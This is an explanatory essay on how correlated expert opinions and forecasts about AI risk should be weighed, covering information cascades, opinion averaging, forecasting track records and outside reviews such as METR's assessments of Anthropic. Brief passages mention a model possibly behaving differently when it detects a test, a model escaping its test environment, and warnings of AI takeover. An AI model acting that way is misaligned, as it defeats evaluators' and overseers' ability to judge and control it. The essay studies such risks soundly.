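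If a typical researcher's forecast is off by 10 years, the average of 350 independent forecasts will typically be off by about six months. If the forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the average will typically be off by about three years, and with a correlation of 0.3, by about five and a half years.

These correlations are only illustrative, because nobody has measured how closely AI experts' errors match. But it doesn't take much copying to produce them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model in which everyone has some chance of copying a single opinion leader. If each person copies the leader a third of the time and otherwise judges independently, two people will both copy one time in nine, which makes ρ about 0.11. If they copy 55% of the time, ρ is about 0.3.

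The formula treats every pair of people as equally alike, but real experts come in clusters. Suppose the errors of ten people from a separate cluster correlate at 0.3 with one another but not at all with the errors of the 350. Those ten are worth 2.7 independent opinions, almost as many as the 350, whose errors also correlate at 0.3 with one another.

A more exact calculation would have to include who had talked to whom. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, argue that the standard tools for combining dependent evidence work well for a few sources but fail once the sources talk to one another in a social network. They think the problem is what these tools can represent, so faster computers wouldn't fix it. The effective number is therefore best used as a rough guide to scale.

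### How a sensible queue goes wrong

The formula takes the correlation as given. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how people can end up copying one another even when nobody wants to conform.

Suppose researchers decide one at a time whether to sign a letter. The letter's claim is equally likely to be true or false. Each researcher has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. They can see whether earlier researchers signed, but not their evidence. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

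The first researcher follows her own evidence. If she signs, the second can infer that her evidence supported the claim. If his evidence also supports it, he signs. If it doesn't, the two cancel out, and he tosses a coin.

Suppose the first two researchers have both signed and the third researcher's evidence is against the claim. Allowing for the possible coin toss, the two signatures favour the claim by about 3 to 1. Her own evidence counts against it by only 7 to 3, so she signs as well. The fourth researcher learns nothing from her signature, because she would have signed whatever her evidence was. He is therefore in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him. This pattern is called an information cascade. If neither of the first two signs, a cascade of refusals starts in the same way. If only one of them signs, their decisions cancel out and the third researcher relies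 on her own evidence, as the first did.

If the claim is true, the chances after two people are:

| First two researchers | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both sign, starting a correct cascade | 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 ÷ 2) | 59.5% |
| Neither signs, starting a wrong cascade | 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 2) | 19.5% |
| Only one signs, so the queue starts again | 0.7 × 0.3 | 21.0% |

Each new pair faces the same chances until a cascade starts, so about 25% of cascades are wrong (19.5 ÷ (19.5 + 59.5)), whether the claim is true or false. A single researcher acting alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so a queue of thousands does only slightly better than one person. If 21 researchers showed each other their evidence and took a majority vote, they would be wrong less than 3% of the time.

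The first people to decide strongly influence everyone after them. If the best-informed person decides first, everyone else copies them. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that those who decide later would be better off if the first person knew slightly less than the others rather than slightly more, because the second person would then still use his own evidence. But the organisers of an open letter usually approach the most eminent people first.

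Cascades are also fragile. Even a very long one rests on the evidence of about two people, so a little public news can overturn it. When private evidence is right 75% of the time, a queue of 1,000 ends up in the correct cascade 81% of the time. One public piece of evidence of the same quality raises this to 86% on average, and ten raise it to 98%. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that something similar happened in a village in New Mexico, where the share of 84 growers planting a new hybrid corn went from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. The new corn yielded three times as much as the old, but by 1949 only 3% were planting it, because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse.

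In 1997 the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt reported a laboratory test of the model. One urn held two light balls and a dark one, and another held two dark balls and a light one. A die roll determined which urn was used. Students took turns drawing a ball in private and announcing which urn they thought it came from, and earned money for a correct answer. The ball indicated the right urn two thirds of the time. A cascade formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which earlier answers gave somebody a reason to ignore their own ball, and some of these cascades settled on the wrong urn.

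Later experiments used queues of 20 and 40 people. Most cascades broke down because someone eventually trusted their own ball over the crowd. When an opposite cascade replaced the first, the change was more often from wrong to right than from right to wrong. So real people copy others less than the model assumes, which helps everyone behind them in the queue.

An open letter resembles the model because readers can see each signer's decision but not the evidence behind it. A long essay or a forecast published with its reasoning fits the model less well, because readers can see the evidence and look for mistakes.

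### One person whom everyone follows

People who discuss AI for years revise their opinions many times. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of this, in which everyone repeatedly replaces their estimate with a weighted average of their own and other people's. If enough of them listen to one another, directly or through others, they eventually agree.

Suppose 100 researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% on average, and one famous colleague puts it at 50%. They all then revise their estimates in rounds. Each researcher gives 80% weight to their own latest estimate and 20% to the colleague's, while the colleague gives 90% to their own and 10% to the researchers' average.

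| Round | Famous colleague | Average of the other 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 45.5% | 14% |
| 2 | 42.4% | 20.3% |
| 5 | 37.5% | 30% |
| 10 | 35.4% | 34.2% |

The researchers' estimates are heading for 35%, although the average of the 101 original estimates was 5.4%. The colleague's starting estimate has two thirds of the weight in the final figure, and would even with 100,000 researchers. If all the original errors were independent and equally large, the final figure would be about as accurate as the average of two people's estimates.

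Nobody in this example is gullible. The researchers give their famous colleague only a fifth of the weight in each round, but that influence adds up over many rounds because the colleague barely listens to them. If the colleague had started at 0.1% instead, the group would settle below 2%.

The economists Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson proved in 2010 that as a group of this kind grows, its answer approaches the truth only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero. Otherwise that person's error remains in the group's answer, however many others join. Following someone who knows far more than everybody else may still be sensible, but the group's agreement is not evidence that this person knows more, since the group would have agreed anyway.

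### Does discussion make a crowd wiser?

Experiments with real crowds have given conflicting answers. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues reported asking 144 students in Zurich factual questions about Switzerland, such as the length of its border. Each student answered every question five times, and some saw other students' answers between attempts. Those who did gave increasingly similar answers and became more confident, but the group as a whole was no more accurate. The answers could bunch together so tightly that the truth lay at the edge of their range, which would mislead anyone who used the range to judge the uncertainty.

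Damon Centola, who had run the experiment with health buddies, got a more encouraging result in 2017 with Joshua Becker and Devon Brackbill. They put 1,360 people into groups of 40 and asked them to estimate things such as the number of calories in a meal. In the decentralised groups, each person saw the average answer of four others and could revise their own twice. The average answer of these groups became more accurate, because people with poor first guesses tended to revise them more than people with good ones did.

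In the centralised groups, everyone saw the same central person's answer. These groups moved towards that answer, which made them more accurate if it was on the same side of the group's average as the truth, and less accurate otherwise. This is close to what the averaging model predicts.

*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and concluded that the results depend on how people's first guesses are distributed as well as on the shape of the network. For example, if most people guess a little too low and a few guess absurdly high, the average may be further from the truth than a typical person's guess, so following one typical person could help.

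Nobody knows which pattern applies to AI risk. The decentralised groups improved because the people with better guesses were more reluctant to change them. Someone who knows a lot about food has good reason to be confident about calories, and has probably checked some guesses against a label. In the debate over AI risk, Yudkowsky and LeCun have both kept their opposing views for years, though at least one of them is badly wrong.

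*Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* cites evidence that people can change their predictions for the worse after seeing how confident others are. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* explains that when most people start with the same bias, discussion pulls them closer together around the wrong answer. Their agreement can then be mistaken for knowledge. The same paper proposes giving more weight to people who resist the influence of others. On AI risk, this would mean listening mainly to the most stubborn people in both camps.

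### When a borrowed opinion still counts

Copying can make agreement weaker evidence, but the philosophers David Coady and Jennifer Lackey think that people who copy a belief can still add support for it, because they don't usually copy at random. If someone would have noticed a mistake and didn't find one, that is further evidence for the belief.

Barnett considers a version of the logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer but has a 50% chance of catching any mistake. Suppose the question is true-or-false, Beth is right 80% of the time, and Chad never changes a correct answer. If he ends up agreeing with her, how likely is their answer to be right?

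| What Chad did | Odds that the shared answer is right | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Copied without looking | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Copied, with a 50% chance of catching a mistake | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Worked it out alone, with Beth's ability | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Copied, with a 90% chance of catching a mistake | 40 to 1 | 98% |

A good checker can therefore be worth more than a second person working independently. Pilditch and colleagues similarly point out that dependent sources are sometimes more informative than independent ones, which most people don't expect.

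Adding checkers helps only if they can catch different mistakes. If ten checkers each had an independent 50% chance of catching any error and none found one, the odds would rise from 4 to 1 to about 4,000 to 1. If all ten had learned to look for the same half of the possible errors, the odds would rise only to 8 to 1, the same as with one checker. A programmer such as Tallinn may be good at finding gaps in the logic of an argument about AI and much worse at noticing a false assumption about how governments behave.

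Coady makes a broader claim, which Alexandra (2014) finds persuasive in a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*. Even if most climate scientists accepted that humans are warming the planet because a few colleagues had convinced them, Coady argues, their agreement would still count as evidence. This is because they have what he calls meta-expertise, the ability to tell who really knows the subject. They chose to believe these colleagues rather than the dissenters, whereas Goldman's slavish followers would have believed their guru whatever he said.

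This defence is stronger for climate science than for AI risk. Climate scientists can judge each other's work by their field's established methods. AI researchers can similarly recognise who understands neural networks, so the respect that so many of them have for Hinton and Bengio is evidence that the two do. It is less clear that they can recognise who is good at predicting whether companies and governments would stop a dangerous system in time, since hardly anyone has a track record on that question.

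Barnett's own test is whether somebody could have predicted the agreement in advance. If they could have been certain of it, the second opinion adds no evidence, even if it comes from an excellent judge. In one of his examples, Dawn asks three reliable friends for their answers and adopts the most popular one. She may well be right more often than any of them, but anyone who already knows their answers learns nothing from hers.

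Hinton has given two estimates of the existential threat from AI, his own and a lower one that takes other people's opinions into account. The lower estimate may well be the better one to act on. But anyone averaging the estimates of many experts should use the higher one, because the lower one already reflects the opinions of other people who may be in the average.

### The 350 signatures

The organisers of the 2023 statement first showed it to Hinton and a few other prominent scientists, which is how a cascade would start. Most signatories had also seen the same chatbots and heard similar arguments. But many were scientists who would have noticed an obvious mistake in their own field, and some had reached their views long before.

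So the effective number of independent opinions is probably far below 350, but nobody knows how far. Suppose a reader initially gives the signatories' claim a 1% chance of being true, and thinks that each independent expert who agrees should double the odds. If the correlation between opinions is 0.3, the signatories count as about three such experts, which would raise the chance to about 7%. If it is 0.1, they count as about ten, which would raise it to about 91%. (This treats the effective number as a count of separate votes, which is only approximately right.) The reader could therefore end up doubtful or nearly convinced, depending on which of two modest-sounding correlations is correct.

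The example also overstates the evidence, because a list of signatures includes only people who agreed. The effective number describes an average over everyone in a group, including those who disagree. To use it properly, a reader would need to know how many people saw the statement and declined to sign, and why.

By Barnett's test, some signatures were much stronger evidence than others. Hinton had been warning about extinction for weeks, so his signature was no surprise. An employee's signature was also fairly predictable once the chief executive had signed. A signature from LeCun would have been very surprising, and therefore better evidence than another hundred from people who already worked on AI safety.

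### Staff who see the same unreleased models

When Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026, some of his colleagues quickly agreed with him in public. They could see models that the company hadn't released, which gave them an advantage over most outside experts. But they did not each confirm the danger independently. Using the example of two doctors who give the same diagnosis, Pilditch and colleagues distinguish three ways that two sources can agree without being independent. All three could apply to the staff of an AI company.

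| Reason for agreement | Two doctors | Two employees |
|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | They read the same test result | They saw the same internal test of a model |
| Conferring | One told the other the diagnosis | They discussed the danger before either went public |
| Shared background | They had similar training | They had read the same writers before joining |

Someone who sees only that the two agree can't tell these apart. According to Pilditch and colleagues, people tend to overlook the repetition when sources share evidence, but are better at allowing for a shared background. Readers may therefore notice that two employees belong to the same movement but miss that they are describing the same test.

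The employees' agreement is good evidence about what happened in the test. Alexandra mentions research, going back to the 1940s, which found that workplace rumours tend to be accurate and become more accurate as they spread. Colleagues care whether a rumour is true, some of them can check it, and they know who is unreliable. Employees at the company that built the model would scrutinise a story that it had escaped from its test environment in the same way.

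The claim that such a model will one day kill everyone can't be checked in the same way, because nobody at the company can look up the answer. Alexandra points out that a false rumour can thrive in a group if it fits what the members already believe. If the internal tests are misleading, perhaps because the model behaves differently when it detects a test, 50 employees who trust them are no less likely to be wrong than one. Agreement from staff at a rival company with different models would add more evidence, though less than it seems to if both companies hire from the same circle.

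One well-informed source can still be worth more than many poorly informed ones. If only the staff have seen a model, their report may be the best available evidence about it, even if it counts as little more than one opinion.

### Sceptics who repeat one another

Andrew Ng's joke about overpopulation on Mars has had the same effect on the other side. Each engineer who repeats it may sound like another expert who has considered the danger and found it remote. An engineer who looked for a flaw in Ng's comparison and found none would add some evidence about AI, as the more careful Chad does, but one who just laughed and passed the joke on would add almost none.

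Sceptics also share evidence. Many of them remember earlier decades when researchers promised human-level machines and failed to deliver. They are right to remember this, but it is the same evidence however many of them cite it. A thousand engineers whose errors correlate at 0.3 provide about as much evidence as three independent opinions, whether they are sceptical or worried.

People who say nothing are even harder to count. Most AI researchers signed neither a warning nor a rebuttal, and each side can interpret their silence as support. Some disagreed, some were busy, and some were waiting to see what their colleagues would do.

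The superforecasters in the 2022 persuasion tournament may have overlapped in their thinking as much as the experts they argued with, because they had learned similar habits, such as starting from how often comparable events have happened. The disagreement was largely between two ways of judging an unfamiliar danger, so counting the people on each side would help as little as it does with the chickens. The difference is that somebody has checked how often each method is right for chickens.

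## How accurate has the field been, and what would make its errors less alike?

Nobody can check yet who is right about extinction, but both worried and sceptical people have made forecasts about AI that can now be checked. Recent forecasts that turned out wrong mostly predicted too little progress. Many were wrong for the same reason, which affects how much we can learn from the forecasters' record.

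### Ten misses that amount to about one

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 events a 70% chance. She is well calibrated if 14 of them happen, overconfident if only 10 do, and too cautious if 19 do. A single event is weak evidence about her calibration, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten.

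Counting hits and misses like this works only if the events are unrelated. Suppose she gives each of ten AI milestones a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, and eight of them arrive. If the milestones were unrelated, a well-calibrated forecaster would see eight or more arrive only about once in 13,000 attempts, so she would seem very badly calibrated.

But all ten depend on how fast AI improves. Suppose she thought there was a 20% chance of fast progress, which would give each milestone an 80% chance, and an 80% chance of slow progress, which would give each a 5% chance. Together, these give her 20% forecast for each milestone (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5%). Even if those beliefs were reasonable, eight or more milestones would arrive about one time in seven. Her one surprise was how fast AI improved, and that made all eight milestones more likely. The formula for the effective number of independent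 opinions also applies to forecasts, and it makes her ten worth about 1.6 independent ones.

### Who expected too little

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it by less. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and not by much. Someone who assumed that whatever company heads promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

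| Forecast | Who made it | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
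| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | More than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's explanation suggests that some of the five failures in the table had a common cause. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Todd also misjudged how scores rise. With steady progress, going from 2% to 4% on a test takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one quickly.

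Todd chose which forecasts to score, and a different selection might make the forecasters look more accurate. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected that AI would have little effect on employment or economic growth by now.

### The tournament's first results

The persuasion tournament of 2022 gives a fairer test, because the organisers wrote the questions in advance. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that now have answers. On four of them, about AI, the institute compared the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

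| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The actual score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The actual score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| The actual score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

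On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Together, these results probably favour the experts' understanding of AI by odds of around three to one, close to what one question would give, because all four outcomes depended on how quickly the same kind of system improved. Multiplying the four ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1, but that would be reasonable only if the outcomes were unrelated.

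The superforecasters' skill on politics and economics didn't carry over well to AI benchmarks, but across all 38 questions they and the experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, so they don't underestimate every technology. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

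### Errors in the other direction

Some people expected faster progress than occurred. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own research and becomes superintelligent within three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. With more data, they raised this to about 75% in July. For example, they had expected a score of 85% on a test of software repairs by mid-2025, and the best system scored 74.5%, but revenue slightly beat their forecast.

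A different group of forecasters did well at predicting AI progress in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and AI reached 40.7%, but their forecast for a test of hacking skill was 20 percentage points too low. An older check, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, looked at milestones that AI researchers had forecast in AI Impacts' 2016 survey and found that the researchers had predicted six too early and six too late.

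So the field doesn't always expect too little progress. It did in a period when progress sped up and many forecasters doubted that the speed-up would last. A forecaster who now raises their estimates because last year's were too low is assuming that progress will again exceed expectations. It may, but the many missed forecasts are much weaker evidence of this than their number suggests.

### Everyone moves at once

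Kokotajlo's forecasts moved both ways in 2026. In January he said that AI would take longer than he had expected to write software on its own, as TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) reported. By April his median date for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. (This means an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.)

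Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attribute the April change largely to new data from the testing group METR. METR measures an AI's "time horizon", which is how long a person would take to do the software tasks that the AI can complete. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. The three forecasters called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence on when AI would automate coding. In August, they wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that relying on the trend had "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. Adding two other methods hardly changed their forecast dates.

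On 5 November, METR published a study of Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article about the study, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been gaining points on a combined set of tests 1.9 times as fast as before. METR guessed that AI's own contribution to research accounted for about 80% of the extra speed.

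Five days later the AI Futures Project forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. A company with such an AI would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without its AI researchers. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) names METR's report as the biggest single reason for the change.

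Other people also changed their forecasts. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people revising their timelines in response to METR. Paul Christiano warned of a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to expect superintelligence by 2030.

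### How much of this was one report?

The AI Futures Project tried several methods, and they gave similar dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |
| Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 | The recent speed-up |
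| Extending the share of research tasks that AI handles at Anthropic | Late 2027 | A graph that Anthropic published |
| Extending the growth in how much AI speeds up software research | July or December 2027 | For the later date, what staff say about their own speed-up |
| Extending staff's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 | What staff say about their own speed-up |

The five methods agree to within about a year and a half, but they are not fully independent. The first and third start from data about one company, and the last two share a source. If Anthropic's recent gains came partly from something that won't continue, or if its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of these dates would be wrong for the same reason.

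METR's figure is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and when METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The forecasters attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI. At 1.9 times the old speed, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives the 1.7 they used. At 1.1, the same calculation gives 1.08, which is almost no acceleration. The 80% is also a guess, and if the true share were 40%, AI would have raised the speed from its old level to about 1.4 times that level, assuming the 1.9 is right.

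METR also concluded that growth in the computing power used for training couldn't explain the speed-up, but the public version of the report leaves out the specific evidence. So outsiders have to trust METR on a point that matters a great deal to the forecast.

It was still reasonable for people to revise their forecasts in response to METR's report, but it would be a mistake to count each revision as a separate observation. Christiano's revision adds especially little to the report, since METR began as a project of his research centre. Sentinel's may add more. Its co-founder, Nuño Sempere, had argued that people in AI safety hear a biased selection of arguments, so one would not expect him to agree with them readily. If his group looked for faults in METR's evidence, its revision has some value as a check, though it contains no new measurement.

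Mowshowitz thinks many people took too long to believe Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both been describing rapid internal progress for months. He asks why anyone needed "three people from METR" to convince them. On this view, there was already evidence beyond METR's report, and the report only made people more willing to accept it. He also thinks some people then overreacted, and he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The best way to find out who is right would be for another organisation to repeat METR's measurement at another company.

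### Why a good record on AI progress isn't a record on catastrophe

Suppose two people both give a 50% chance that AI will far surpass humans by 2035. One thinks such an AI would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other thinks 0.2%, so their overall estimates of catastrophe are 10% and 0.1%. After a year of startling progress, both raise the 50% to 90%, and their overall estimates become 18% and 0.18%. They have been equally accurate about AI's abilities, but their estimates of the risk still differ by a factor of 100.

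The tournament's results fit this. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were not noticeably more or less worried than the least accurate. This is weak evidence, since only a few of the resolved questions were about AI and most participants were about equally accurate. More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level AI exists, though this too is about what AI can do. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%.

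Forecasts of AI's abilities have so far been a poor guide even to its ordinary effects. AI did far better in mathematics than almost anyone expected, but employment and economic growth were close to what most forecasters had predicted. A catastrophe depends on still more things, including what goals the systems pursue and whether companies and governments stop them in time.

Skill on one type of question may not carry over to another. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, raises this concern about AI forecasters, which now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. Nobody knows yet how quickly their advantage fades on less ordinary ones, and the same doubt applies to people. A forecaster can learn from the results of hundreds of elections and product launches, but can't practice predicting human extinction this way.

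The speed of progress is still relevant. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert attributed 67% of global catastrophic risk to AI if AI progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. Anyone who dismissed the danger only because they thought human-level AI was a century away has lost that reason, though any other reasons they may have need to be judged separately.

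### Saying where an estimate came from

The easiest remedy for double counting is for people who quote a date for advanced AI to add a sentence saying how they got it. Clarke suggested doing so in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (October 2022). Someone might say, for example, that they put their own numbers into Ajeya Cotra's model after 30 minutes' thought, or that they have no independent view and no idea whom to believe. Clarke suspected that the whole community's knowledge of timelines came from about ten people, and that everybody was treating everybody else's dates as fresh evidence.

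One reader of Clarke's post had tried to trace a forecast to its source. In 2018, more than a dozen people told this reader that AI would soon pass a certain threshold. Asked why, they said smart people they trusted thought so. The reader spoke to a couple of those trusted people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later. The dozen people had passed on a good forecast, but they were all repeating the same one.

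There is no direct evidence that Clarke's rule improves forecasts, and people may not be able to follow it accurately. Another reader pointed out that someone who hears "AI is ten years away, for these technical reasons" may think they are responding to the reasons when they are deferring to the speaker. People in AI safety may also become more confident in short timelines because a critic they don't respect, such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, has argued for long ones, so a complete answer to Clarke's question would include the people one has learned to ignore.

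Publishing estimates from both before and after adjusting for other people's views, as Hinton did, is more informative than publishing only the adjusted one. Suppose three researchers independently put the chance of a catastrophe at 2%, 10% and 40%. If each then moves halfway towards the average of the three and publishes only the result, readers will see about 10%, 14% and 29%. The gap between the highest and the lowest will have halved, although nobody has learned anything about AI. If the researchers publish both figures, readers can average the independent estimates and compare the two sets to see how much the three trust one another.

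The main drawback of publishing independent impressions is embarrassment. A researcher who would act on a figure of 29% may not want a newspaper to print their independent impression of 40%. Still, publishing even an approximate independent impression, with a note on who influenced it, would be better than publishing only the figure they would act on.

### Writing estimates down before the meeting

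A group that wants to know what its members think should ask them before they discuss the question. Members can write down their estimates and reasons privately, look at the full range, and then argue. This takes a few minutes per meeting, leaves a record of how far the discussion moved people, and prevents the most senior person from setting everyone's starting point.

The tournament gives some support for combining estimates. The participants' median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation, about the difference between an average forecaster and one who beats five out of six others. But the median did not beat simple trend extrapolation, and it can't remove an error that everyone shares. Hardly anyone expected a gold medal in mathematics by 2025, so no way of combining their forecasts would have predicted one.

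Cheap AI forecasts could make groups' errors either less or more alike. A group could use one as an extra opinion, since a model has no career in AI safety to protect. But if every group consults the same two or three models, all trained on the same essays, the groups' errors will become more alike. It would be sensible for each group to make its own forecast before consulting a model.

### Letting outsiders see the evidence

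These habits help people count existing evidence properly, but an outside reviewer with access to a company's private records can add new evidence. In October 2026 METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals nobody intended.

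METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Someone counting opinions would record that METR and Anthropic agreed, and would miss METR's reasoning, which is the most useful part of the review. If limited ability keeps the risk low, the risk will rise as the models improve, and two weeks later METR estimated that they were improving about twice as fast as before.

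Access also changed METR's opinion. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A hundred outside experts reading only the public version would have shared the same overly favourable impression, so one reviewer who saw the omitted examples was more useful on that point than all of them.

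This remedy has the best evidence behind it but is also the hardest to carry out. METR's study in November took 11 weeks, and the company has to agree to let the reviewers in. Readers then have to trust the reviewers about whatever stays secret. The remedy could also replace one shared source with another. METR's time horizons helped move the forecasts in April, its study of Anthropic moved them in November, and it also reviewed Anthropic's claims about safety. If METR has a blind spot, a large part of the field now has it too. A second team with different funders, training and methods would therefore be more valuable than a second report from METR.

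### Should researchers talk to each other less?

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) simulated scientists choosing between an old method, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that may be better or worse. Each scientist starts with a random opinion of the new method. Those who think it is better try it. The rest use the old method, so they learn nothing about the new one from their own work. After each round, the scientists see the results of the colleagues they are connected to and revise their opinions.

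Suppose the new method succeeds 60% of the time and the old one 50%. A scientist who tries the new method ten times still has about a 17% chance of seeing four successes or fewer. If everybody sees every result, an unlucky run early on can convince the whole community to give up on the new method, leaving nobody to discover the mistake. If each scientist hears only from two neighbours, the result spreads slowly, and people further away keep testing the new method for long enough to correct the mistake. In Zollman's simulations, sparsely connected communities took longer to settle but more often settled on the better method.

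Zollman described a real case in a later paper. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no sign of bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed in the 1980s that the idea had been right. If a few laboratories hadn't heard about the 1954 study, or had refused to believe it, they might have found this out decades earlier.

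*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) finds that this result holds only when the problem is hard, for instance because the two methods are nearly equal or each scientist collects little data. Otherwise, full communication is just as reliable and much faster. Zollman also found that stubbornness among scientists can have the same benefit as poor communication, but that a community with both may never agree.

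His model applies better to AI safety research than to forecasts of extinction, because researchers can test whether a method for supervising AI works. His result is most likely to hold when questions are difficult, experiments are noisy and only a few laboratories can run them, as is the case in AI safety. Researchers in the field also read the same forums daily, so if one well-known researcher reports a failed experiment, the field could abandon a promising method within a week. Funders could guard against this by paying one or two teams to keep working on methods that most of the field has abandoned.

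Isolating forecasters from one another takes time, and people who expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 don't think they have much. Lifland and colleagues published their November forecast quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and they warned that it might contain modelling errors. But forecasters could get some of the benefit of isolation by waiting a few days. When the next METR report appears, each group could write down its new dates and reasons before reading any other group's, though they would all still have read the same METR report.
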